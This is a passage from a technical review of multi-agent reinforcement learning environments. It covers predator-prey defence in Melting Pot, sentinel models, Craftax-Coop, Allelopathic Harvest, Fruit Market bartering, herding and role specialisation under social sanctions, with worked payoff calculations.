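Plentiful apples make an acorn less attractive because the prey gives up more apples while it eats and loses more if a predator removes it for 200 steps. With an apple every 10 steps and a 30-step acorn, the risk limit of 39 per cent corresponds to about 1.7 per cent on each step. If picking apples for those 30 steps also carries a 20 per cent risk, the limit rises to 50 per cent. At the end of an episode, it rises to 83 per cent because the prey no longer has 200 steps to lose.

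Safe grass affects the choice between acorns and apples more than any of these factors. If the prey can carry the acorn to grass without danger, only the length of the trip matters. If the prey could otherwise eat an apple every 10 steps, the acorn is worth more as long as the whole trip takes less than 180 steps.

A similar calculation applies to leaving the herd. Agapiou and colleagues point out that a lone prey is more likely to be first to any food it finds. If it would pick twice as many apples alone as in a herd that keeps it completely safe, it gains by leaving as long as it can survive for more than 200 steps, on average, between captures. Both calculations include only the prey's own return. But a prey that eats an acorn in the open or wanders off also leaves its companions with one fewer prey in the count, so self-interested prey may do both more often than is good for the group.

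### The four maps and their test scenarios

| Map | Predators and prey | Food | Shelter and likely strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alley Hunt | 5 and 8 | Apples in a maze | Prey must get past a narrow exit near the safe grass and avoid dead ends |
| Open | 3 and 10 | Apples and acorns in a large central field | Prey can graze as a herd or carry acorns to safe grass |
| Orchard | 5 and 8 | Apples to the north, acorns to the east | Carrying acorns to the nearby safe grass is the better strategy |
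| Random Forest | 5 and 8 | Acorns only | No grass is fully safe, but small patches force predators to go around |

Of the maps' 22 test scenarios, 12 test predators. In six, a full team of focal predators hunts unfamiliar prey, and in the other six, one focal predator joins unfamiliar predators. Predators also face cooperation problems. In Alley Hunt, a predator that eats a rival leaves fewer hunters at the exit, which helps the prey escape. In Orchard, the prey can leave the grass in two directions, so the predators have to split up to guard both. When most of the prey go for apples, most of the predators should block the way north, while at least one watches the acorns. A single focal predator has to cover whatever gap the others leave.

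Six of the ten scenarios that test prey put a single focal prey among bots. Only the other four, one on each map, fill every prey position with focal agents and so test whether a trained group defends itself. In Alley Hunt, the focal prey must work together to hold off the predators long enough to get through the exit. In Random Forest, they must stay close together as they run between patches of grass.

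In Open, the ten focal prey can do well without a herd. Agapiou and colleagues describe the acorn strategy as relatively individualistic, because a prey that eats in the grass hardly needs companions. They suggest that in Orchard the strategy probably works best if every prey follows it, since the prey are then often near enough to support one another. That protection would be a side effect of going to the same place for food. A high return on either map is therefore poor evidence that prey have learned to defend each other.

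The baseline results can't settle this because they include only returns, not how often prey stayed together or how a group responded to an attack. Agapiou and colleagues list the games in which standard agents failed to generalise at all, and predator-prey is not among them. For most games not on that list, they report scores above random play with significant room for improvement.

In one predator-prey scenario, a single focal prey shares Random Forest with seven unfamiliar prey and five predators. This was the only predator-prey scenario in which even the exploiter did no better than random play. One prey may have little influence on whether it survives there, because it has no safe grass and no control over its companions.

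### Coordinated defence and costly defence

"Cooperative defence" covers two problems that need different tests. The first is coordination, which resembles the Stag Hunt. Every prey is safer in a herd that outnumbers the predators, so each wants to join if enough others do. The main obstacle is that a prey might arrive to find too few others. The second problem arises when the animal that watches or fights bears the burden while the rest benefit. Each prey would then prefer that another do it, even if they all know exactly where to stand.

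Under Melting Pot's rules, the prey's main problem is coordination. A prey can also give up reward to defend a companion that is eating, by passing up an acorn of its own so that it still counts as a defender. To detect this, researchers would have to compare what the defender earns by staying with what it would earn by eating or leaving, and the baselines include no such comparison.

There is very little evidence on costly defence by prey. Wolfpack and MAgent's pursuit game show cooperation among predators. *PredPreyGrass* (HBP1969, 2026), a recent model published under a username, rewards agents only for reproducing. It is intended to explore cooperation and free riding, but the behaviour it illustrates is cooperative hunting. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026), which uses continuous space instead of cells, prey developed distinct collective behaviours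 after training. However, moving as a group can benefit each prey individually, so it is not evidence that any of them made a sacrifice.

### When keeping watch is selfish

Biologists have studied a similar question about animals that look out for predators while others feed. Pilgrim, Bate and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Eyes and Sentinels in Selfish and Cooperative Groups*, gave each animal *i* the fitness

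fᵢ = b(S) − c(vᵢ), where S = v₁ + … + v_N

Here vᵢ is how much the animal watches, and c(vᵢ) is what it loses by watching, mainly missed feeding. The benefit b(S) depends on the total amount of watching, S, and is the same for every animal. It levels off as S grows, because watching can at best remove the danger completely.

Who keeps watch depends on how the burden of watching grows. In an open field, an occasional glance is a small burden, but each further bit of watching adds more than the last. If one animal watches more than a second, another glance is a greater burden for the first, but benefits both equally. The first animal therefore cuts back and the second does more, until all watch equally. Biologists call this "many eyes".

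Where there is a tree or a mound, climbing it takes a lot of effort, but watching from the top takes little more. The animal that has climbed can then watch with the least effort, so it becomes the sentinel, watching more while the others stop.

Pilgrim and colleagues found the same two patterns whether each animal maximised its own fitness or the group's average. Simulations with 16 animals gave the same result. So a single guard watching over a feeding group is not by itself evidence of altruism.

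The two motives differ in how much they lead the guard to watch. In an example with illustrative numbers, one of 16 animals does all the watching at a cost of 1 per unit, and the benefit is b(S) = 10(1 − e^(−S)). The benefit function has the form that Pilgrim and colleagues used in their simulations.

| Sentinel's watching | 0 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's fitness | 0 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
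| Fitness of each other animal | 0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Group total | 0 | 142 | 154 |

The sentinel maximizes its own fitness by watching 2.3 units. Watching up to that point is selfish, even though its companions gain more than it does. Watching beyond that, up to the group's best amount of 5.1 units, is altruistic because it lowers the sentinel's fitness by 1.8 and raises the combined fitness of the other 15 animals by about 14. Even a selfish sentinel would do better if another animal watched instead, so the animals are playing a version of Chicken.

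A guard may also benefit from watching more. The lookout post may be safer than the feeding ground, the first animal to see a predator may have the best chance of escape, and an animal that has already eaten loses little by not feeding. Field evidence is mixed on how far these benefits explain the behavior of real sentinels. Some work on meerkats supports "safe, selfish" guards, while other studies of sentinels find signs of cooperation.

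Greater danger can lead a group to rely on a guard even if its members' motives stay the same. In the model, if the penalty for watching first steepens and then flattens, groups switch from having many members watch to having one sentinel as the threat grows. Selfish groups switch at a higher level of threat than cooperative ones.

These results depend on animals adjusting to what the others do. If each animal inherited a fixed level of watchfulness, sentinels would not last in a selfish group, because an animal that watched less would get the same protection with less effort. Agents that learn side by side adjust to one another, so a selfish sentinel could plausibly emerge in a grid world too.

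The model assumes that the whole group benefits when one animal spots a predator, but Melting Pot is poorly suited to showing this benefit. Its prey see nine rows ahead and only one behind, so a companion facing the other way could notice a predator first. But prey have no action for raising the alarm, so the others would have to infer the danger from their companion's movements.

### Craftax-Coop: protection as an assigned job

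An environment can also give the job of protection to one agent. Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Craftax*, did this when they adapted Craftax, a single-player survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights through nine levels of increasingly difficult enemies. Their cooperative version, Craftax-Coop, has three agents with fixed roles:

| Role | Special abilities |
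|---|---|
| Forager | Only agent that can hunt for food, grow crops and collect water; can carry more of both |
| Miner | Only agent that can make pickaxes, place torches and place the stones that shelter sleeping agents |
| Warrior | Does twice the basic damage to enemies; only agent that can make swords of stone or better |

The Miner and the Warrior die of hunger or thirst unless the Forager sends them food and water, and the Warrior can't make a stone sword until the Miner sends it stone. To trade, an agent broadcasts a request, which another agent has 10 steps to fulfil from any distance. An agent dies when its health reaches zero, but a teammate can revive it by walking up to it. The episode ends only when all three are dead. Each agent earns a reward the first time it completes an achievement, such as making a particular tool, and all three share every reward. The maximum team reward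 is 581.

Al Omari and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps with MAPPO, with independent PPO (which lacks MAPPO's shared view of the game during training) and with PQN, a fast form of Q-learning. The three methods ended with similar returns. MAPPO's was the lowest, although its agents traded the most and were the most successful at making stone swords. PQN's agents never learned to make these swords.

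Most of the trained agents died of thirst or hunger. Food and water affect health only many steps later, so the agents had trouble learning to collect and share them. MAPPO's returns rose noticeably when the researchers added a reward of 0.1 for each unit of food or water gained and a penalty of 0.1 for each unit lost. Training for four billion more steps helped much less, adding only 2 per cent of the maximum reward, and by the end fewer than 2 per cent of episodes reached even the third level.

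These results give little evidence of whether a Warrior will protect its teammates. Making a stone sword counts as an achievement, so the team earns reward for it even if the Warrior never defends anyone. Al Omari and colleagues report trades, achievements and returns, but not how often the Warrior defended its teammates when an enemy attacked them.

The Warrior's role is also assigned, so we can't learn from it how guards emerge. Since all rewards are shared, a Warrior that risks its life for the Miner is not sacrificing its own reward for the Miner's. The difficulty lies in exploration, coordination and credit assignment. Testing whether the Warrior still helps when fighting lowers its own return would require giving each agent its own reward, as the less specialised Craftax-MA from the same paper allows. To find out whether agents can divide the work themselves, the test would also have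 to let any of them become the Warrior.

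## Farming environments: planting a common crop, trading harvests and keeping a herd

Agents in Commons Harvest can preserve an orchard just by leaving apples on the trees. In Allelopathic Harvest, a Melting Pot game, somebody has to work before there is anything to pick, and the agents may disagree about what to grow. The game is named after allelopathy, the suppression of one plant by another.

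### The rules of Allelopathic Harvest

Sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants, initially split equally among red, green and blue. All the berries start unripe. A player can change an unripe berry's colour with a planting beam, and eats a ripe one by walking over it. Eight players earn 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other eight earn 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other.

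On each step, an unripe berry ripens with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ times the number of plants of its colour. If all the plants are unripe, the expected number of berries that ripen per step is

5 × 10⁻⁶ × (red² + green² + blue²)

where each word stands for the number of plants of that colour. An even mix gives about 0.20 berries a step, and a single colour gives about 0.61. Over an episode of 2,000 steps, that is roughly 25 berries per player in a mixed field and 76 in a field of one colour, provided that players eat the berries as soon as they ripen. The table converts these harvests into returns. It assumes that everyone eats an equal share of each colour, and it ignores the time spent planting.

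| Field | Player who prefers red | Player who prefers green |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 34 | 34 |
| All red | 151 | 76 |
| All green | 76 | 151 |
| All blue | 76 | 76 |

Every player does better when the crop is all one colour than when colours are mixed, even if it is the colour they like less. But the two groups want different colours, and each player would rather eat than plant. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) call the first the start-up problem and the second the free-rider problem.

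The ripening rule makes the first plantings nearly useless to the group. Starting from an even mix of colours, turning one green plant red adds only 0.02 berries to the total harvest over an episode. It mainly replaces some green berries with red ones, and players who prefer green have an equal reason to change the plant back. When two-thirds of the field is red and the other two colours have a sixth each, the same planting increases the harvest 175 times as much per step.

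By then, players are tempted to let others do the planting. With 1,000 steps left, one more red plant in that field yields 1.75 extra berries, of which the planter can expect to eat about 0.11. A player harvests about 0.019 berries per step on average, so planting still increases the planter's total harvest if it takes no more than five steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, however, the planter's share is worth only about 0.011 berries now, less than the average harvest from one step. Short-sighted agents are therefore likely to stop planting too early to maximize even their own total return.

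### How agents settle on a colour

Köster and colleagues used an earlier, larger version with 24 players, 685 plants, five colours and episodes of 8,000 steps. They separated the two problems by changing the starting field and the players' tastes.

| Starting field | Tastes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | All the same | Highest harvest |
| One colour | Four equal groups | Highest harvest, with no replanting |
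| Five colours | All the same | Lower harvest |
| Five colours | Four equal groups | Lowest harvest |

Agents that preferred different colours kept a single colour once they had it, but had difficulty establishing one. Even when all the agents preferred the same colour, they stopped increasing its share at about 58 per cent of the field. Köster and colleagues attribute this to free riding. They trained the agents with a discount factor of 0.99, so the discounting of distant rewards may also have contributed.

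When agents preferred different colours, a colour spread widely only if enough agents preferred it, and even a large group did not always succeed. In one long run, 11 agents preferred red, and three groups of 5, 4 and 4 preferred other colours. Each group first planted its own colour, but the blue group then began planting red, and the yellow group later did too. Köster and colleagues call this a convention because the agents were planting a colour that could not be predicted from their tastes alone.

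Among four groups of equal size, agents settled on whichever colour the researchers had made brighter on the screen, even though brightness was irrelevant to the harvest. Groups whose members all cared equally about their colour did better than groups in which a few members cared especially strongly, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

In another test, the researchers filled each episode's 24 places by drawing at random from 12 trained networks, so the most common taste varied between episodes. The agents did not learn to adjust their planting to the current group, so these conventions resembled habits. One Melting Pot scenario requires this adjustment. Four agents that prefer red join twelve bots that tend to plant green, and Agapiou and colleagues say the four have to accept green.

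### When punishment helps

Players can also hit one another with a beam. In the 2020 experiments, a hit removed the target for 200 steps, and agents converged more firmly on one colour when the researchers disabled the beam. Agents can use such a beam to drive rivals away from berries, but this does not encourage planting.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, tested whether punishment would help if agents agreed on whom to punish. They used 16 players and 384 plants, with half the ripening probability of the Melting Pot version. A first hit freezes a player for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit within 50 steps removes it for 25 steps and reduces its reward by 10. Players take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey after eating, so others can often recognise a free rider by its colour.

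Each agent also had a network that learned to predict, from what the agent saw, whether the group would punish the player in view. It learned from every hit and every missed opportunity to hit, including those between other players. The agent received a bonus of 0.2 for hitting a player when the network predicted punishment, and a penalty of 0.4 for hitting one when it did not. The researchers stopped training the prediction network partway through. In a related two-river version of Clean Up, groups whose prediction networks kept learning did well at first and then declined.

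Across 20 runs, the most common colour rose to more than half the field on average, and returns were higher than for ordinary agents, even after subtracting the penalties for being hit. The number of hits hardly changed, so the improvement must have come from how agents used their hits. The method reinforces whatever pattern of punishment appears early in training, so some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. In the two-river game, agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves also did better than ordinary agents, though public information worked better.

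These experiments show that a shared standard of punishment can get agents planting the same crop. But the researchers rewarded agents for enforcing the standard, so the results don't show that selfish agents would learn to enforce it without that reward. An arbitrary standard may even give agents useful practice at enforcing and following rules. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020) studied a different foraging game with a taboo on poisonous berries. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped agents learn to punish violations and to avoid committing them.

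### Fruit Market: offers, hunger and travel

Different tastes are an obstacle in Allelopathic Harvest, but in Fruit Market they give agents a reason to trade. Apple farmers are more likely to succeed when they harvest from an apple tree but get more reward from eating bananas, and the reverse is true for banana farmers. The designers assign these abilities and tastes, much as Craftax-Coop assigns its roles, but farmers can choose what to harvest and whether to trade.

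A farmer makes an offer such as "two apples for one banana". If another farmer within trading distance makes the matching offer and both have enough fruit, the game swaps the fruit immediately. Each farmer also has a hunger meter that refills when the farmer eats any fruit. A farmer loses a substantial amount of stamina if the meter runs out, and a small amount when crossing any of the map's three rings of water.

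As an illustration, suppose an apple farmer can harvest 10 apples or 3 bananas in 100 steps, and earns 4 for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. For a banana farmer, the fruits are reversed. Without trade, the apple farmer does best by harvesting 3 bananas, for a return of 12. If it spends 20 steps travelling to meet a banana farmer, it still has time to harvest 8 apples, and the banana farmer can bring 8 bananas.

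| What they do | Apple farmer's return | Banana farmer's return |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 12 | 12 |
| Eight swaps of one apple for one banana | 32 | 32 |
| Four swaps of two apples for one banana | 16 | 36 |

Both farmers gain at either exchange rate, but each prefers a different one. Travel can rule out a rate that would otherwise be acceptable. If crossing the water reduces the apple farmer's reward by the equivalent of 3 units each way, the less favourable trade leaves it with only 10 units, and it does better to stay at home and harvest bananas.

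### What agents needed before they would trade

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) trained general-purpose agents in this environment from scratch, each on its own reward. The agents learned to produce, trade and eat fruit. Production, consumption and prices mostly moved as introductory economics predicts when the researchers changed conditions that affect supply or demand.

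Prices also varied across the map according to which fruit was plentiful nearby. After these differences appeared, some agents became middlemen. For example, one banana might buy two apples in a region full of apple trees, while the fruits trade one for one elsewhere. An agent with one banana can buy two apples in the first region and exchange them for two bananas in the second. It gains a banana without harvesting anything, and the trip is worthwhile if that banana is worth more than the time and stamina spent. Nobody assigned the middleman role, so agents taking it up is stronger evidence of learned specialisation than an apple farmer harvesting apples.

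Agents failed to learn to trade when they could exchange goods only through general actions such as dropping an item or giving it to someone. Johanson and colleagues explain that an agent has no reason to give something away until others have learned to give something back. Agents consistently learned to trade when the environment provided swaps that happened either in full or not at all. The researchers also found that the rewards, the design of the agents and whether agents could eat the goods they traded could help or hinder trade.

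The built-in swap also removes a social dilemma. Without it, two farmers who each hold one fruit that the other prefers would face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the rewards above, each earns 4 if both hand over their fruit and 1 if both keep it. If only one hands its fruit over, that farmer earns nothing and the other earns 5. Fruit Market's rules prevent this kind of cheating, so trade there shows that agents can find profitable exchanges and adjust their prices, but not that they can trust each other to keep a bargain.

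### Keeping a breeding herd alive

A herd, like an orchard, can feed a group indefinitely, but overuse can wipe it out. In *A Sustainable Ecosystem through Emergent Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ritz, Ratke and colleagues (2021) trained up to three predators to hunt prey that reproduce. The animals move continuously through a two-dimensional space rather than on a grid, adjusting their speed and direction.

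Only the predators learn, while the prey flee according to a fixed rule. Each prey can reproduce only if no predator is within its view, enough time has passed since it last reproduced, and the population is below a limit. A catch earns a reward of 10, divided equally among the predators close to it. In some experiments, predators can starve. "Herding" here means letting the prey population recover before hunting again, since the predators do not feed or guard the prey.

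In one demonstration with two predators and at most six prey, the predators could not hunt early in training, then caught every prey, and finally kept about two alive until the end of the episode. Perolat and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in their orchard, but recovery there depended on agents driving one another away. The predators instead increasingly alternated between moving fast and staying nearly still, which suggests that they had learned to wait.

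Group size may partly explain the difference. With two predators, each can expect to catch about half of the extra prey that result from its restraint, a much larger share than in an orchard with twelve agents. Ritz and colleagues suggest another reason: when the last prey dies, both predators lose all future reward, whichever one caught it, so both can learn to avoid this outcome.

Herding also depended on how long predators could survive without a catch. When there were few prey at the start, no herding emerged if predators would soon starve, but herding was most common if their initial survival time was longer. Hungry predators may destroy a herd because they cannot survive long enough to benefit from sparing it.

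The researchers then made the prey harder to catch, to see if predators would hunt together. They removed the walls, so that predators could no longer corner prey, and slowed the predators down. The table shows the share of catches with both predators nearby, when there were ten prey at the start, with a top speed of 0.08.

| Radius that counts as nearby | Predator speed 0.03 | 0.035 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
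|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 73% | 48% | 22% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 76% | 56% |

Slower predators hunted together more, although sharing a catch halved each one's reward. As in Wolfpack, the wider radius may raise the share of joint catches only because it counts more distant partners. This share also doesn't reflect how many prey the predators catch. In one setting with a threat of starvation, almost every catch was joint, but in 96 per cent of episodes the predators either caught nothing or failed to preserve the herd. With three predators, at most 59 per cent of catches were joint in any setting, though all three had to be nearby for a catch to count as joint.

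### When specialising pays

Trade makes specialising worthwhile for farmers with different abilities. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, asked when agents with equal abilities should specialise. Their answer depends on how much time a team saves if every agent does the whole job independently. They estimate the speed-up from adding an Nth agent as

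S = 1 ÷ Σᵢ (fᵢ ÷ sᵢ), where sᵢ = min(N, Bᵢ) ÷ min(N − 1, Bᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the fraction of the total time that subtask i takes, and Bᵢ is the number of agents that can do it at once. For two agents, sᵢ is 2 if both can do the subtask at once and 1 if they have to take turns. The formula adapts Amdahl's law, which gives how much faster a program runs on several processors.

Suppose two cooks make soup, and half the work is cooking in a pot. With only one pot and everything else done in parallel, S = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2) = 1.33. With a second pot, S is 2, because each cook can make whole soups without getting in the other's way. When S is low, having both cooks do the whole job saves little time, and they will probably do better by dividing it, for example with one bringing onions while the other serves.

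The researchers tested this in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game on a grid in which two agents share the reward for delivering soup. They varied the recipes, workstations and layouts to create 3,200 kitchens, trained pairs of agents in each, and examined the pair with the highest reward. To measure specialisation, they compared how often each agent performed actions such as fetching onions or serving soup. A score of 0 means both agents divided their effort among these actions in the same way, and 1 means they had no actions in common.

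As predicted, agents specialised less when S was higher, with a correlation of −0.49. Average specialisation was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two. A second experiment kept every kitchen at 5 × 5 cells to remove the effect of size. The correlation strengthened to −0.67, and a classifier using only S correctly identified 91 per cent of the test cases as high or low specialisation. The treatment of narrow passages is less clear than the rest of the method. The formula requires the number of agents that can pass, but the paper measures congestion, which is higher when less movement is possible.

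Agents sometimes specialise for reasons other than efficiency. In a third experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues enlarged the kitchens without changing the best strategy. Agents making three-onion soup specialised more and earned less when they had more space to explore. Learning one part of a job can be easier than learning all of it, so a stable division of labour may mean that agents stopped learning too soon.

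The formula also omits the main reasons to specialise in some of the farming worlds. It assumes equal ability, so it doesn't apply to Fruit Market, where players differ in ability. It also assumes that players lose nothing by switching tasks, but in Clean Up, cleaners and harvesters save time by not walking back and forth. In Allelopathic Harvest, many players can plant at once in different parts of the field, so there is little need for permanent planters. A player who only planted would also earn no reward, because the game gives the others no way to compensate it.

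## Settlement and pasture games: choosing to hunt, herd, clean or guard

Players in Allelopathic Harvest cannot pay one another for planting. Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, let agents pay or fine their neighbours and tested whether this led self-interested agents to take on unpaid jobs. They built two games. One combines food, cleaning and defence in a settlement, and the other is a shared pasture.

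### Picking a role by trial and error

The 100 agents stand on a 10 × 10 grid, one to a cell, and never move. Each interacts only with its eight neighbours. The grid wraps around, so an agent on the right edge has neighbours on the left edge, and one in the top row has neighbours in the bottom row.

On each step, every agent chooses a role from a short list and receives a reward r. The researchers suggest thinking of a step as a week or a month. An agent keeps one estimate for each role and corrects the estimate for the role it has just played:

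Q(role) ← Q(role) + α [ r − Q(role) ]

An agent usually picks the role with the highest estimated value and occasionally tries another at random. If the learning rate α is 0.1 and the agent values hunting at 2, a reward of 6 from hunting raises its estimate to 2.4.

This is a simpler form of the Q-learning in Gathering, with no observation and no term for future reward. The agents are as short-sighted as they would be with a discount factor of 0. When a herder strips the grass, its estimate for that role goes up, and nothing connects the choice with the empty pasture later.

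### The settlement: food, waste and raids

Agents in the settlement choose among four roles. Foragers can always find some food. Hunters can earn more, but only if at least five agents in a neighbourhood hunt at the same time. Cleaners and soldiers earn nothing from the game.

Waste builds up in each cell by a fixed amount per step until it reaches a maximum. The game subtracts the waste level d from the agent's payoff, which cannot fall below zero:

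payoff = max(0, food − d)

A cleaner stops the build-up in its neighbourhood. Raids strike each cell with probability P and take the agent's whole payoff for that step, unless a soldier is in the neighbourhood. Raids are random events, unlike the predators in Melting Pot, which agents control.

A group in which everybody hunts averages 6 per agent when there is no waste and no raids. The table shows the expected total for a 3 × 3 block of agents when all nine hunt and when the middle one becomes a soldier. The block is surrounded by other hunters, with no waste and no other soldier nearby.

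| Chance of a raid on each cell | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine hunters | 48.6 | 27 | 0 |
| Eight hunters and a soldier | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| What the soldier gives up by not hunting | 5.4 | 3 | 0 |

The block gains from having a soldier once the chance of a raid is above one in nine. At 50 per cent, the soldier gives up 3 on average and its neighbours gain a total of 24. But the soldier earns nothing, so its estimate of the role's value falls towards zero and it goes back to looking for food.

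When raids are certain, an agent loses nothing by being the only soldier, because it would have earned nothing anyway. Once another soldier protects its cell, however, the agent can earn 6 by hunting. The dilemma therefore involves greed but not fear, much as in Clean Up.

### The pasture: grazing and growth

In the second game, considerate herders take a little grass and greedy herders take a lot. Workers take none, but grass grows faster in the cells they occupy. The grass D in a cell follows the logistic growth equation, which biologists use for populations with limited room:

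dD/dt = (c + w)(1 − D/K) D

K is the most grass a cell can hold, c is the natural growth rate and w is the extra growth from a worker, which is 0 in cells without one. The table uses K = 100 for illustration and sets both c and w to 0.27, a value the researchers used.

| Grass in the cell | 0 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per step without a worker | 0 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
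| Growth per step with a worker | 0 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 4.9 | 0 |

Herders can take up to 6.8 units a step from a half-full cell indefinitely. If they keep taking more, they will empty it, and it will stay bare for the rest of the run. Regrowth in Commons Harvest works in a similar way. Herders graze on randomly chosen cells in their neighbourhood, so one herder may eat the grass that another leaves.

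### Payments that depend on roles

After the agents have collected their rewards, they sanction their neighbours in a second stage. A matrix with one row and one column per role determines the amounts. The entry for hunter and soldier, for instance, is the amount that each hunter gives to each neighbouring soldier, or takes from it if the number is negative. The matrix has 16 entries in the settlement game and 9 in the pasture game. Yaman and colleagues call the matrix a social norm and each non-zero entry a rule.

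Sanctions move reward from one agent to another without destroying any. In other grid worlds, a hit from a punishment beam may instead remove reward from the target without giving it to anyone. An agent with no reward cannot give any to others or have any taken from it.

Suppose each hunter pays 0.5 to every soldier next to it, and raids strike with a probability of 50 per cent. A soldier among eight hunters then receives 4, which is more than the 3 it could expect from hunting without protection. A second soldier beside the first would receive only 3.5 from its seven hunting neighbours, less than the 5.5 it would keep after paying if it hunted under the first soldier's protection. Any payment between 0.375 and 0.75 attracts a soldier to a place that has none and discourages a second from joining it. This may explain why, in the trained groups, agents in protective roles ended up spread across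 the grid with little overlap between the areas they served.

Payments can also get hunting started. A lone hunter among eight foragers catches nothing, which is why groups without sanctions all settle on foraging. If each forager pays the hunter 0.5, it receives 4 even without a catch. More agents then try hunting, and once five in a neighbourhood hunt, hunting is worthwhile without payments. These payments end when no foragers are left to make them, but soldiers and cleaners must be paid for as long as the group needs their work.

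### How the norms evolve

A computer search, rather than a person, sets the matrix entries. It starts with random entries, changes them slightly and lets a group of agents learn their roles under the new matrix. If the average payoff rises, the search keeps the change. It tests each matrix several times because the agents experiment with other roles, which makes the result partly random.

Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning*, the published version of the study, added a penalty on the number of rules:

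fitness = average group payoff − λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.2, a norm loses 0.2 for each rule, or 1.6 for eight rules, so an extra rule is worth keeping only if it raises the average payoff by more than 0.2. The researchers favour simple norms because children and newcomers learn them more easily, and because a complicated system of rules may take a lot of resources to run.

The researchers ran the search 30 times in each of five settings per game. These are the settlement results with λ at 0.2:

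| Setting | Maximum waste | Chance of a raid | Unpaid roles the group needs | Average number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | cleaners | about 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | soldiers | about 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 50% | both | about 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 100% | both | about 3.5 |

In the first setting, every norm consisted of a single rule, and the whole group learned to hunt. Either foragers gave reward to hunters or hunters took it from foragers. One norm from the fourth setting also includes the other roles. Under it, hunters take 2.28 from each neighbouring forager and give 0.57 to each cleaner and 0.42 to each soldier.

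Without the penalty, the norms averaged more than eight rules in the first setting and even more in the harder ones. The groups earned about as much as they did with the penalty, so most of these rules were unnecessary.

The simpler norms differ more in wording than in effect. In the setting with waste but no raids, Yaman and colleagues list ten evolved norms. In six, hunters give cleaners about 0.6, and in the other four, cleaners take about 0.6 from hunters. As long as the hunters have enough reward to transfer, both rules move the same amount from hunters to cleaners. In the setting with raids but no waste, the listed norms transfer between 0.19 and 0.34 from hunters to soldiers. By the calculation above, any transfer above 0 and below 0.75 should work when raids are certain, so the evolved amounts fit this explanation.

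### Where the pasture failed

The pasture results were less reliable. The growth rates below are those printed in the study, and the outcomes come from searches that used the rule penalty.

| Setting | Extra growth from a worker | Natural growth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Grass cannot recover, and the norms shrink to no rules |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | Mostly considerate herders with a few greedy ones |
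| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 of 30 runs sustained the pasture |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 7 of 30 runs sustained the pasture |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Many runs reached the same two rules |

Yaman and colleagues found these failures only when they penalised extra rules. The successful runs with the penalty did about as well as runs without it, so there was a norm that could save the pasture, but the search usually didn't find it.

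A likely reason is that the search accepts only improvements. Suppose the grass survives only if three rules are in place together. The first two each lower the score by 0.2 and bring no benefit until the third is added, so the search tends to delete them. A norm with no rules then scores better than one with two of the three. In the settlement, each rule is useful almost by itself, because getting agents to hunt raises payoffs even before any of them clean.

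The printed growth rates for settings 2 and 3 are hard to reconcile with the results. In setting 2, grass should grow only where there are workers, yet the sustainable groups consisted mainly of herders. In setting 3, workers should add nothing to growth, yet most of the successful norms reward agents for being workers. The two rates may have been swapped. If so, grass in setting 3 grows only if somebody does work that otherwise earns no reward, which would help explain why that setting was the hardest.

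Yaman and colleagues offer another explanation for workers that add no growth: they prevent overgrazing by keeping a cell free of herders. Rewarding an agent for being a "worker" can therefore amount to rewarding it for not grazing.

### Comparison with selfish, altruistic and planned groups

The researchers compared sanctions with four alternatives. Selfish agents learned from their own payoffs, without sanctions. Altruists learned only from their neighbours' average payoff, and mixed agents gave equal weight to their own payoff and their neighbours'. In the fourth, a search chose a fixed role for every cell, so the agents had nothing to learn.

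In both games, the planned groups did best, followed by groups with sanctions, then both kinds of altruist, and finally selfish agents. The selfish agents all foraged in the settlement, and in the pasture they all became greedy herders and soon used up the grass.

When raids are certain, even a perfect plan cannot reach an average payoff of 6, the most a hunter can earn. Each soldier protects at most eight others, so at most 88 of the 100 agents can earn anything, and the average stays below 5.3. Comparing a group's payoff with the planned group's is therefore fairer than comparing it with 6.

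The comparison with altruists is less fair because the search fitted a separate norm to each setting and scored it on the group's payoff, while the altruists learned without such help. The altruists' result shows that caring about neighbours does not guarantee a good division of labour, a problem that altruistic agents also had in Clean Up and Commons Harvest. But sanctions might not beat an altruistic reward tuned with as much effort.

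How well the norms work also depends on how fast the agents learn. Yaman and colleagues took norms that had evolved with a learning rate of 0.1 and tested them on agents with other rates. At 0.01, groups mostly reached similar results, but more slowly. At 0.5, they usually did worse, perhaps because agents settled on a poor set of roles before exploring enough. Norms evolved for either of these rates worked about as well as the originals.

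### Who pays for enforcement

The agents choose only their own roles, and the matrix sets the sanctions by determining how much reward each agent transfers and to whom. The experiments therefore show that selfish agents respond to sanctions, but not that they would impose them.

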